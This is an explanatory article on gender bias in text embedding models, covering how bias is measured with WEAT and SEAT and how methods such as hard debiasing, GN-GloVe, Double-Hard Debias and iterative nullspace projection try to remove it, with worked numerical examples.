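# Removing gender bias from embedding models: methods, responsibility and limits

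## What is an embedding model, and what does it mean to call one biased?

An embedding model is software that turns text into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding. The list represents a word, a sentence or a whole document, and texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. Search engines, CV-matching tools and chatbots that look things up before they answer rely on embeddings because a computer can compare two lists of numbers much faster than two passages of text.

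Embedding models also learn associations between gender and other things, especially occupations, from their training text. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues made the problem famous with the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker", and researchers have proposed ways to remove such associations, or "debias" the models, ever since. Whether debiasing works depends a good deal on what "biased" means, and people in the field use the word for two things: how the vectors are arranged and how a finished application treats women and men.

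### Vectors and cosine similarity

Commercial embeddings often run to a thousand numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model gives these vectors:

- nurse = (3, 4)
- doctor = (4, 3)
- gravel = (4, −3)

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. To get it, multiply the vectors number by number, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together:

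cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Each of these vectors has length 5, so the cosine between nurse and doctor is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, and the cosine between nurse and gravel is (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors don't affect the cosine, so using (30, 40) for nurse would give the same results.

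A search engine built on embeddings scores each candidate document by how similar its embedding is to the query's, then returns the documents with the highest scores. Small differences in score can change the order. If "engineer" is slightly closer to CVs that mention a men's football team than to CVs that mention a women's team, a search for "engineer" will rank the first group higher, even though the query doesn't mention gender.

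### Static, contextual and sentence embeddings

Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014) are the oldest models still widely used in this research. They produce static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. For example, "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a place that holds money.

Contextual language models such as BERT and GPT-2 read a whole sentence and give each word a vector that depends on its neighbours. An engineer who wants one vector for the sentence can average the word vectors or take the vector at one fixed position. Both methods work less well than one might hope, because developers trained these models to predict words, not to make cosines meaningful. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) compared pairs of vectors from a random sample of 2,000 in each of several models.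 The average cosine was 0.19 in GloVe, but 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2, so almost any two vectors from the latter two models looked similar.

Companies now sell sentence and document embedding models for search. Developers typically make these models by training a language model further on pairs of texts, moving the vectors of matching texts closer together and the others further apart (contrastive training). Examples include OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models, Cohere's Embed, and the openly available BGE, E5 and Qwen3-Embedding. They produce one vector for a whole CV or web page. Much of the debiasing literature is about static word vectors, and its findings may not apply to these newer models.

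### Where the gender associations come from

Embedding models learn gender associations from their training text, without anyone adding them deliberately. One version of word2vec is trained by repeatedly predicting a missing word from the words around it and adjusting the vectors after each prediction. In GloVe, the similarity between two words reflects how likely they are to occur near each other. If "nurse" appears near "she" and "her" more often than near "he" and "his", training moves its vector towards the female words. The same process puts "nurse" near "hospital", which is the kind of association training is meant to capture.

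The associations in an embedding model partly reflect who does which jobs. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) measured how strongly GloVe vectors for 50 occupations were associated with female words. The result correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in US statistics. But text also has biases of its own. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that in OntoNotes, a standard collection of training text, over 80% of the entities marked by a gendered pronoun were male. Mentions of men were more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

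Some of these associations are part of a word's meaning. A grandmother is female by definition, so "grandmother" should lie near "she", and a model that lost this association would be worse at English. But nurses can be men, and one US nurse in ten was a man in the labour statistics that Zhao and colleagues used. The model has the proportion about right, but errors arise when an application uses it to make assumptions about a particular person. Somebody has to decide which associations are part of a word's meaning, because the vectors don't mark the difference.

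The line between bias and ordinary meaning may be harder to draw than lists of occupations suggest, because abstract words such as "justice", which nobody would list as stereotypes to correct, may also carry gender associations. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, compared human ratings of how concrete or abstract some 100,000 English words and phrases are with their gender associations in 12 language models, old and new, open and closed. Abstract terms tended to lean male in all 12. The effect is modest (an average correlation of −0.17 between maleness and concreteness), but for single words it remained, on average, after they removed nouns for people and explicitly gendered terms.

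### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues also devised the measure that most later work uses, the Word Embedding Association Test or WEAT. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people pair up words. WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say career words and family words), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say male and female words). For each target word w it takes a difference of average cosines:

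s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A positive value means that w lies closer to the male words. The effect size then compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

Here is a tiny case with invented cosines and only one word in each attribute set.

| Target word | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
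|---|---|---|---|
| salary (X) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| office (X) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| home (Y) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| wedding (Y) | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The career words average 0.10 and the family words −0.10, a difference of 0.20. The standard deviation of the four values is 0.141, so d = 0.20 / 0.141 = 1.41. Scores range from −2 to 2, reaching 2 only when all the words in X have the same value of s and all the words in Y share a lower one.

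Dividing every s in the table by ten shrinks the difference to 0.02 and the standard deviation by the same factor, so d is still 1.41. A high WEAT score therefore means that the two sets of words separate cleanly in their gender associations, though they may still lie close together.

A permutation test measures significance by splitting the target words between X and Y in every possible way and counting how often the difference is larger than the one observed. The four words here allow only six splits, so no result could be significant. Caliskan and colleagues' career and family test used eight words a side, which allows 12,870 splits. On GloVe, they found d = 1.81 for men's names with career and women's names with family, 1.06 for male terms with mathematics and female terms with the arts, and 1.24 for the same comparison with science in place of mathematics.

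*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) extended WEAT to whole sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into bland templates such as "This is…" or "…is here", embeds the sentences, and applies the WEAT formula to the embeddings. Across seven models, the scores fell as the models got newer. On the test of how names associate with career and family, averaged GloVe vectors scored 1.74 and BERT scored 0.08.

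### What a low score leaves open

May and colleagues warn that the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence, so BERT's low scores do not mean it is unbiased. They also had good reason to distrust those scores. On BERT, the sentence test for mathematics and the arts gave a highly significant result and the test for science and the arts did not, though the two measure almost the same association.

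WEAT tests only the words on its lists. Packer, Halpern and colleagues (2018) point out in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters* that a developer could train a model to drop its negative associations with the 50 names in a test and get a low score, while leaving every other name as it was. WEAT also measures only relative bias, so if career words and family words both lean male by the same amount, the score is zero.

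The crowding of vectors that Ono and colleagues measured also affects WEAT scores. They rescaled the vectors of seven models to spread evenly in all directions, then reran ten WEAT tests on each model. Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. GPT-2's score for mathematics and the arts went from −0.58 to 0.69, which reverses the apparent stereotype. The corrected score is probably better for GPT-2, because rescaling also brought its cosines much closer to human judgements of word similarity. The case for preferring corrected scores is weaker for the two contrastively trained models, which are the closest to today's search embeddings, because rescaling made their agreement on sentence similarity slightly worse.

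Vendors use these tests too. Cohere's *Representation Benchmarks* reports SEAT results for the company's embedding model in a table where a dash means no significant evidence of bias. A dash is weak reassurance, since the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, tried a range of measures on six commonly used sets of embeddings and concluded that no single measure fully captures bias.

### Bias in the vectors and bias in the results

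WEAT and SEAT measure intrinsic bias, which is bias in the embeddings themselves. Extrinsic bias appears in what an application does. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, give the example of a hiring system that wrongly rejects more qualified women than qualified men. Measuring extrinsic bias requires a task, a set of correct answers and a way to tell whom each case concerns, which is much more work than compiling a list of words. Packer and colleagues showed that intrinsic bias can affect an application's output, though this doesn't establish how well one kind of bias predicts the other. They trained classifiers to judge whether film reviews were positive, then added "reviewed by" and a name to the end of 100 short reviews. When the classifiers used ready-made embeddings, the predicted sentiment shifted with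 the name. A control classifier without those embeddings confirmed that they caused the shift, not the reviews.

Researchers also classify the harms that bias causes. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), a survey by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, distinguishes allocative harm from representational harm. A system does allocative harm when it distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, as when a CV search ranks women lower. It does representational harm when it demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out, as when a messaging app answers "Did the engineer finish?" with "Yes, he did". Newer test suites use finer divisions. *GenderBench* (2025), which tests chat models, has separate headings for outcome disparity, stereotypical reasoning and representational harms.

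The debiasing literature often uses two test sets for extrinsic bias. Zhao and colleagues' WinoBias tests coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Each of its 3,160 sentences contains a pronoun and two people described by their jobs, drawn from a list of 40 occupations. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming," the pronoun refers to the farmer, and it still would if it were "he". Some sentences, like this one, require knowledge of the world to resolve, while others can be resolved from grammar alone. The pronoun's gender fits the stereotype for the job in half of the cases and goes against it in the other half, and the measure of bias is the gap in accuracy between the halves.

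Zhao and colleagues tested three systems and found that F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, were on average 21.1 points higher for sentences that matched gender stereotypes than for sentences that contradicted them. On the harder sentences, the best system at the time scored 76.0 when the sentence matched the stereotype and 49.4 when it didn't. But these sentences were deliberately awkward. When the researchers swapped the genders in ordinary OntoNotes text, the same system's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9.

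The dataset in *Bias in Bios* (2019), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, is much larger and closer to recruitment. It contains nearly 400,000 short professional biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. The researchers removed the opening sentence, which states the person's occupation, and had a classifier predict the occupation from the rest. They measured bias as the gap in true positive rates between women and men. For example, if the classifier correctly labels 70 of 100 female surgeons and 85 of 100 male surgeons, the gap is 15 percentage points. Employers don't hire by predicting people's occupations, so this test is a stand-in for allocative harm, not an instance of it. A great strength of the dataset is that it uses text real people put online about real careers.

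### Measured associations in commercial models

*Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of commercial products. It tested whether nine models placed each occupation on a list closer to "woman" or "man", and to "girl" or "boy". Most placed "nurse" and "homemaker" closer to the female words, and "manager" and "captain" closer to the male ones. Beyond that the models disagreed. Amazon's strongest female association was about four times as large as AI21's. Meta's Llama 2 placed every occupation closer to the female words. A model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence placed even "sheriff" there, perhaps because its developers built that version for Chinese. In Cohere's model, "accountant" and "lawyer" were closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy". Vendors have since replaced several of these models,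 and the study is now mainly useful as a warning about how much the results depend on the choice of words.

In *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models*, Chuthamsatid, Potka and Thomo ran a broader test on five newer models. They applied a single-word version of WEAT to the 100,000 most frequent words in each and counted how many were more closely associated with men and how many with women.

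| Model | Female-leaning, top 100 words | Female-leaning, top 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 62% | 63% |
| BGE-M3 | 14% | 46% |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 21% | 33% |
| Google text-embedding-004 | 31% | 29% |
| Microsoft E5-large-v2 | 17% | 14% |

These percentages can mislead because they count a word that leans very slightly as much as "waitress". In the Microsoft model, 86% of the vocabulary leans male, which is more likely to result from the position of the sixteen gender words in that model's space than from tens of thousands of separate stereotypes.

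For *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, wrote 40 job advertisements. Half used "agentic" words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" ones such as "collaborative" and "supportive". In both Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, the agentic advertisements lay closer to male words, with WEAT effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. But the agentic advertisements also had job titles like Regional Director, while the communal ones had titles like Patient Care Coordinator, so the scores don't separate the effect of an advertisement's tone from that of the job's stereotype.

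How much information about gender a current embedding holds is a separate question from how stereotyped it is. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) reports that applicants' self-reported gender could be predicted from OpenAI text-embedding-3-large vectors of their résumés, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts with an AUC of 99.6%. This means that, given one woman and one man at random, the predictor ranked them correctly 99.6% of the time. Any system trained on such vectors therefore has access to gender almost as directly as if it were a field on the application form. This doesn't prove prejudice, since a letter that calls the applicant "she" should produce a different vector from one that says "he".

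Adapting a model to hiring does not seem to reduce gender bias by itself. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025) describes a job-matching model built on MPNet, a general-purpose language model. Both models showed significant associations between gender and occupation on two SEAT tests. The job-matching model scored about the same as MPNet on one test and higher on the other, which uses the European Union's classification of occupations.

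## How is a gender direction removed from word vectors?

Most methods for debiasing static word embeddings build on hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues introduced in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). Hard debiasing finds the direction in the embedding space that represents gender, then removes it from the vector of every word that shouldn't have a gender. It doesn't require retraining the model, so a company can use it on vectors it has downloaded. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried it on a word2vec model that Google had trained on news articles, with 300 numbers for each word. They first scaled every vector to length 1, so that the cosine of two vectors equals their dot product.

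The technique is ten years old but still in use. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, a 2026 paper on removing several biases at once, notes that many language-processing tasks still rely on static embeddings, which need less computing power than contextual ones. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python toolkit for fairness work, includes the same subtraction for words and sentences.

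### Finding the gender direction

Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a rough gender direction. A single pair is unreliable because words have other uses, as when "man" is a verb or an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she/he, her/his, woman/man, Mary/John, herself/himself, daughter/son, mother/father, gal/guy, girl/boy and female/male.

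They combined them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the principal components. For each pair, the method takes the average μ of the two vectors and subtracts it from both, which removes whatever the two words share (a mother and a father are both parents). It then builds a matrix from what is left:

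C = sum over pairs of ½ [(a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ + (b − μ)(b − μ)ᵀ]

The gender direction g is the first principal component, which is the eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue. The averaging has to happen within each pair. A standard PCA routine starts by subtracting the overall average of its inputs, so running it on the ten differences removes what they have in common, which is gender.

One direction seems to be enough for this purpose. In the Google News vectors, the first component explained most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than it would for random vectors. *The Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2020) also found roughly one important gender direction, with the rest close to random. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested whether gender might lie along a curve instead. They built a non-linear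 version of hard debiasing and tried five kinds of curvature, but found no significant improvement over the straight line on WEAT or on stereotypes about professions.

### Choosing the words to neutralise

The method needs a list of the words that should lose their gender. It is quicker to list the words that are gendered by definition, such as "grandmother", and treat all others as neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to find more in the full vocabulary of three million words and phrases, which brought the list to 6,449 entries.

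The classifier made mistakes in both directions. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, point out that the list includes "wolf cub" and omits "godfather". "Godfather" therefore loses its gender, and "wolf cub" keeps whatever gender association it had.

### Neutralising and equalising

To neutralise a word w, the method computes its projection on the gender direction, subtracts it, and scales the result back to length 1:

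w_B = (w · g) g

w_new = (w − w_B) / |w − w_B|

Every neutral word is then at right angles to g. This doesn't yet make it equally close to "he" and "she", because those two words can also differ in ways that have nothing to do with g. The second operation, equalising, deals with that. For a pair a and b with average μ, it computes

ν = μ − μ_B

a_new = ν + √(1 − |ν|²) × (a_B − μ_B) / |a_B − μ_B|

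and does the same for b. Both words get the same non-gender part, ν, plus gender parts of equal size and opposite sign, just long enough to bring each vector back to length 1.

Subtracting μ_B is necessary because "male" and "female" both lie on the female side of zero in the Google News vectors, with "female" further out. Without the centring, the formula would give the two words identical vectors.

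### A worked example

Take three dimensions and let the gender direction be g = (1, 0, 0), with positive numbers on the female side. Suppose the model has these vectors, all of length 1:

- nurse = (0.6, 0.64, 0.48)
- doctor = (−0.28, 0.576, 0.768)
- she = (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- he = (−0.6, 0.8, 0)

Neutralising "nurse" sets its first coordinate to zero, which leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48). That vector has length 0.8, and dividing by 0.8 gives (0, 0.8, 0.6). The same steps turn "doctor" into (0, 0.576, 0.768), which has length 0.96, and then into (0, 0.6, 0.8).

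Equalising "she" and "he" starts with their average, μ = (0.1, 0.7, 0). Subtracting its gender part, (0.1, 0, 0), leaves ν = (0, 0.7, 0). For each new vector to have length 1, its gender part must have length √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.714. "She" becomes (0.714, 0.7, 0) and "he" becomes (−0.714, 0.7, 0).

| Cosine | Original | After neutralising | After equalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse and she | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
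| nurse and he | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| doctor and she | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| doctor and he | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Neutralising alone isn't enough. In the middle column, "nurse" has no gender component left, but it is now closer to "he" than to "she" because the two pronouns also differ in their second coordinate. After equalising, each job is equally close to both pronouns. The cosine between "nurse" and "doctor" also rises, from 0.57 to 0.96, because gender accounted for most of the difference between them.

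Real vectors change far less than this. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the cosine between g and the vectors for 327 neutral occupation words had an average absolute value of 0.08, a measure they call direct bias. Removing the gender component from a vector with a cosine of 0.08 shortens it by only about 0.3%.

### Results on analogies and quality

The main test used analogies. Software searched the vectors for pairs of words that differ in roughly the same way as "she" and "he", and ten US crowd workers judged each of the top 150. The share of pairs that at least half the workers called stereotyped fell from 19% before debiasing to 6% after hard debiasing. The number of pairs they considered appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", stayed about the same. The original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to…" with "nurse", and the debiased ones completed it with "physician".

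Debiasing barely affected scores on the standard quality tests. RG and WS compare the similarity of word vectors with human ratings, and MSR is a set of analogy questions, mostly about grammar.

| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| MSR | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

Analogies are weaker evidence than they seem. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) noted in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that the usual software cannot return a word from the question. When they removed that restriction for the two standard methods, "man is to doctor as woman is to…" gave "doctor", and the famous "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" gave "computer programmer". Bolukbasi and colleagues generated their 150 pairs with a different formula, but it also requires two different words. The fall from 19% to 6% is still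 informative because the same restriction applied before and after, but the 19% itself is weaker evidence of how biased the original vectors were.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also checked whether particular analogies survived debiasing, and the results were much worse. With word2vec vectors from Wikipedia and the original list of gendered words, they found that among strongly gendered analogies, only 16.5% of the appropriate ones survived, while 80.0% of the biased ones did. The problem seems to have been the word list rather than the subtraction. When they kept the subtraction but neutralised a word only if it lay further along a direction built from stereotyped pairs (doctor/midwife) than along one built from definitional pairs (man/woman), 94.9% of the appropriate analogies survived and 36.7% of the biased ones did.

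Gender can also link two words that aren't gendered by definition. In the original vectors, "bookkeeper" and "receptionist" were among the five occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football". After hard debiasing, "receptionist" dropped out of the top five and "infielder" entered it, but "bookkeeper" only moved from second to fourth. Other researchers soon showed that enough of these indirect associations remain to recover a word's original gender association.

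### When subtraction is as good as retraining

Bolukbasi and colleagues did not prove that their method produces the vectors an unbiased text would have produced, but Ethayarajh and colleagues did so for a closely related method. GloVe and the most common version of word2vec in effect compress a huge table of how strongly each word is associated with every other. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, subtracting the gender directions is equivalent to training on text in which every other word is equally associated with both members of each pair of gendered words.

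Hard debiasing as published does not meet those conditions. The theorem requires an engineer to subtract every direction spanned by the pair differences, but hard debiasing subtracts only the first principal component. The theorem also requires vectors with their original lengths, and Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled theirs to 1. It assumes that the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, which 300 numbers per word can only approximate. Even if all three conditions were met, the guarantee would cover only the pairs on the list, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policeman" over "policewoman" if that pair is not on the list.

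### Soft debiasing and other partial corrections

Equalising can destroy useful distinctions. In English one can "grandfather" a regulation, meaning exempt existing cases from it, but nobody "grandmothers" one, and a language model should know the difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed soft debiasing for such cases. It applies a single linear transformation T to all the vectors and chooses T to minimise

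|(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW|² + λ |(TN)ᵀ(TB)|²

Here W holds all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction. The first term penalises changes to the similarities between words, and the second penalises any gender component left in the neutral words. A very large λ gives full neutralising. With λ = 0.2, the setting in the paper, soft debiasing removed less bias than hard debiasing and scored no better on the quality tests. Those results give no reason to prefer soft debiasing, though it may be useful in a particular application.

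Later variants adjust the strength of debiasing more finely. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) lets a user set it separately for each group of words. *OSCaR* (2020) argues that projection also weakens valid associations, such as the one between "pregnant" and "mother". Its method takes two concepts that should be unrelated, makes their directions perpendicular, and then moves other words by varying amounts or not at all.

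### GN-GloVe

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* that errors by the classifier that picks the neutral words affect the result of hard debiasing, and that the method deletes gender information that medicine or social science may need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, trains a new GloVe model and confines gender information to one coordinate of each vector. An engineer can keep that coordinate for a medical application and remove it for a hiring one.

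Training minimises the sum of three terms:

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_G is GloVe's ordinary objective. J_D separates words that are male by definition from words that are female by definition along the reserved coordinate. J_E is the sum of (v · w)² over the neutral words, where w is the rest of the word's vector and v is the gender direction in that space. J_E therefore penalises a neutral word for having any gender outside the reserved coordinate. The researchers set both weights to 0.8 and recalculated v at the start of each pass through the data.

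GN-GloVe is better than hard debiasing at distinguishing words gendered by definition from words gendered by stereotype. One test used the vectors to choose which of four word pairs best matched he/she. The four included a definitional pair, such as waiter/waitress, and a stereotyped pair, such as doctor/nurse. The definitional pair was the best match 97.7% of the time with GN-GloVe, 84.1% with hard debiasing and 80.2% with ordinary GloVe. Most of the definitional pairs had also appeared in training. On 40 questions built from two pairs that had not, the scores were 75% for GN-GloVe, 25% for hard debiasing and 57.5% for ordinary GloVe.

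GN-GloVe removes less gender than hard debiasing, however. The average projection of occupation words on the he/she direction fell from 0.080 in GloVe to 0.052 in GN-GloVe, and to 0.019 with hard debiasing. GN-GloVe also requires training from scratch on the full text, so it can't repair vectors that a company already uses.

### Double-Hard Debias

Hard debiasing assumes that the ten pairs reveal the true gender direction. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspected that word frequency distorts this direction, since common and rare words tend to occupy different regions of the space regardless of meaning. To check, they trained GloVe twice, the second time with extra copies of sentences containing "boy", which made the word more frequent without changing its meaning. The difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man"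 and "woman", and its direction also shifted relative to the other pairs.

Their method removes a frequency direction first and then applies hard debiasing:

1. Subtract the average of all word vectors from each one, and run PCA on the whole vocabulary.
2. Take the 500 most male and 500 most female words in the original vectors, leaving out those that are gendered by definition.
3. For each leading component, remove it from these words, apply hard debiasing, and let a clustering algorithm sort the words into two groups.
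4. Find the component whose removal makes the two groups match the original gender labels least well.
5. Remove that component from the whole vocabulary and apply hard debiasing.

The chosen component was the second for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec. The table gives results for GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia. A clustering score of 50% means the groups are random with respect to gender. The last two columns give the gap in F1 score between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped WinoBias sentences.

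| Vectors | Clustering | WEAT, career and family | WEAT, science and arts | WinoBias gap, harder sentences | WinoBias gap, easier sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100.0% | 1.81 | 0.88 | 29.0 | 15.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 100.0% | 1.82 | 1.02 | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.1% | 1.55 | 0.16 | 19.7 | 2.3 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 55.5% | 1.53 | 0.15 | 7.7 | 0.9 |

The clustering result makes Double-Hard Debias look better than it is, because the method chooses which component to remove by minimising that same score. On WEAT, which wasn't used to choose the component, it scores almost the same as hard debiasing. The WinoBias results are the best evidence for it, though they may not be very stable. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap on the harder sentences for GN-GloVe (12.0) than for hard debiasing (19.7). The GN-GloVe paper used the same type of coreference system and found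 a larger gap for GN-GloVe (20.5) than for hard debiasing (15.7). Given that disagreement, a difference of a few points is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Neither form of hard debiasing did much to reduce the association between gender and career or family words. The career and family test words no longer had any component along g, but the career words still lay closer to the men's names, evidently because men's and women's names also differ in other directions.

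### What each principal component contains

An obvious response is to remove more than one direction. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tested this on three static models, GloVe, word2vec and fastText. They ran PCA on the differences between definitional pairs such as he/she. In one series they removed the first k components together, increasing k step by step, and in the other they removed one component at a time, leaving the others in place. After each removal they measured direct bias, WEAT, how far the vectors had moved on average, and how many of each word's nearest neighbours had stayed the same.

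The first component explained about 48% of the variation among the pair differences, the first five together nearly 80%, and the first ten over 93%. These percentages describe only the listed pairs, so they don't measure how much of the gender information in the whole vocabulary each component holds.

Removing the first component reduced direct bias almost to zero in all three models, and removing any later component by itself made almost no difference. WEAT scores fell more slowly as Kresin and colleagues removed more components, sometimes rose again, and changed little when they removed any single one. Removing more components also moved the vectors further from their original positions and left them with fewer of their original neighbours.

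Some of these results follow from the arithmetic. Direct bias is a word's projection on the gender direction, so if that direction is the first component, or close to it, removing the component must bring the measure to about zero. Kresin and colleagues don't specify how they set the direction. The average displacement also can't fall as more components are removed, because each subtraction is at right angles to the earlier ones and can only add to the distance. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee the findings on WEAT and on neighbours, so these are more informative. But they are presented as normalised graphs, which show the shape of the trend but not how many neighbours a word typically loses.

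They conclude that no number of components is best to remove for every model and measure. But their results give engineers a reason to remove only one, since removing more adds distortion without reliably reducing either kind of bias.

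## Is the gender information gone after debiasing?

Hard debiasing and GN-GloVe leave most of the gender information in the vectors. A debiased "nurse" may be equally close to "he" and "she", but a simple classifier can still identify it as a word that leaned female before debiasing. Later methods, known as concept erasure, come with a proof that linear predictors can no longer recover gender. Methods aimed at all predictors, including nonlinear ones, do well in tests but have no equally strong guarantee.

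### Gonen and Goldberg's tests

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the debiased vectors published with the original hard debiasing and GN-GloVe papers. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, labelled each remaining word male or female by its position on the he/she direction before debiasing, and checked whether the labels could be recovered from the debiased vectors.

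In the clustering test, an algorithm sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without seeing the labels. In the classifier test, a support vector machine that could draw curved boundaries learned from 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and then classified the other 4,000. The neighbour test measured the correlation between a word's original lean and the number of its nearest neighbours that had originally leaned male.

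| Test | word2vec | Hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would score 50% on the first two tests. Gonen and Goldberg also repeated three WEAT tests, using people's names as the male and female words. All three associations remained statistically significant after both kinds of debiasing, though the one for science and the arts was barely significant after hard debiasing (p = 0.047).

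The classifier result is the strongest of these. Clustering is less reliable because the algorithm finds the largest split, which may not be gender. In Wang and colleagues' clustering test, which used other GloVe vectors, the two methods ranked in the opposite order.

A high score may also partly reflect differences in topic rather than prejudice. The words that leaned most female included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and those that leaned most male included "rookie" and "training camp". A classifier can recover many of these labels from any vectors that separate babies and clothing from sport. The same information could still do harm in an application. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a CV classifier that learns from biased past decisions to favour men, relying on stereotypical cues rather than pronouns.

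### Why the other coordinates reveal gender

The nurse and doctor example from the previous section shows how this happens. Its first coordinate was the gender direction, with positive numbers on the female side. Here are the same two words with two more job words added.

| Word | Original vector | After neutralising |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.80, 0.60) |
| receptionist | (0.28, 0.92, 0.27) | (0, 0.96, 0.28) |
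| doctor | (−0.28, 0.58, 0.77) | (0, 0.60, 0.80) |
| engineer | (−0.60, 0.22, 0.77) | (0, 0.28, 0.96) |

The first coordinate is now zero for every word. But "nurse" and "receptionist" have a larger second coordinate than third, while "doctor" and "engineer" have a larger third, so a classifier can recover the old labels by comparing those two coordinates. In a real model, they might reflect something like contact with the public or technical vocabulary, which differ between jobs that mostly women do and jobs that mostly men do.

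Hard debiasing also changes very little else. Occupation words typically have such small gender components that removing them changes the cosine between two of these words by at most about 0.01. Words that were neighbours before debiasing therefore mostly stay neighbours.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded by letting a classifier find the directions to remove. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works like this when there are two groups:

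1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights define a direction w, scaled to length 1.
2. Subtract each vector's component along that direction: x_new = x − (x · w) w. The classifier is now useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat until no linear classifier does better than chance.

In the four-word example, the classifier would find the direction that compares the second and third coordinates. Removing it turns both "nurse" and "doctor" into (0, 0.70, 0.70), and both "receptionist" and "engineer" into (0, 0.62, 0.62). This removes the gender information, but also any difference between "nurse" and "doctor". Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates and lose much less information.

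Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the three WEAT associations were no longer significant. Learning which directions to remove was much more effective than taking them from word pairs such as she/he. A linear classifier was 54.4% accurate after ten rounds of INLP, but still 80.7% accurate after the removal of ten directions given by such pairs.

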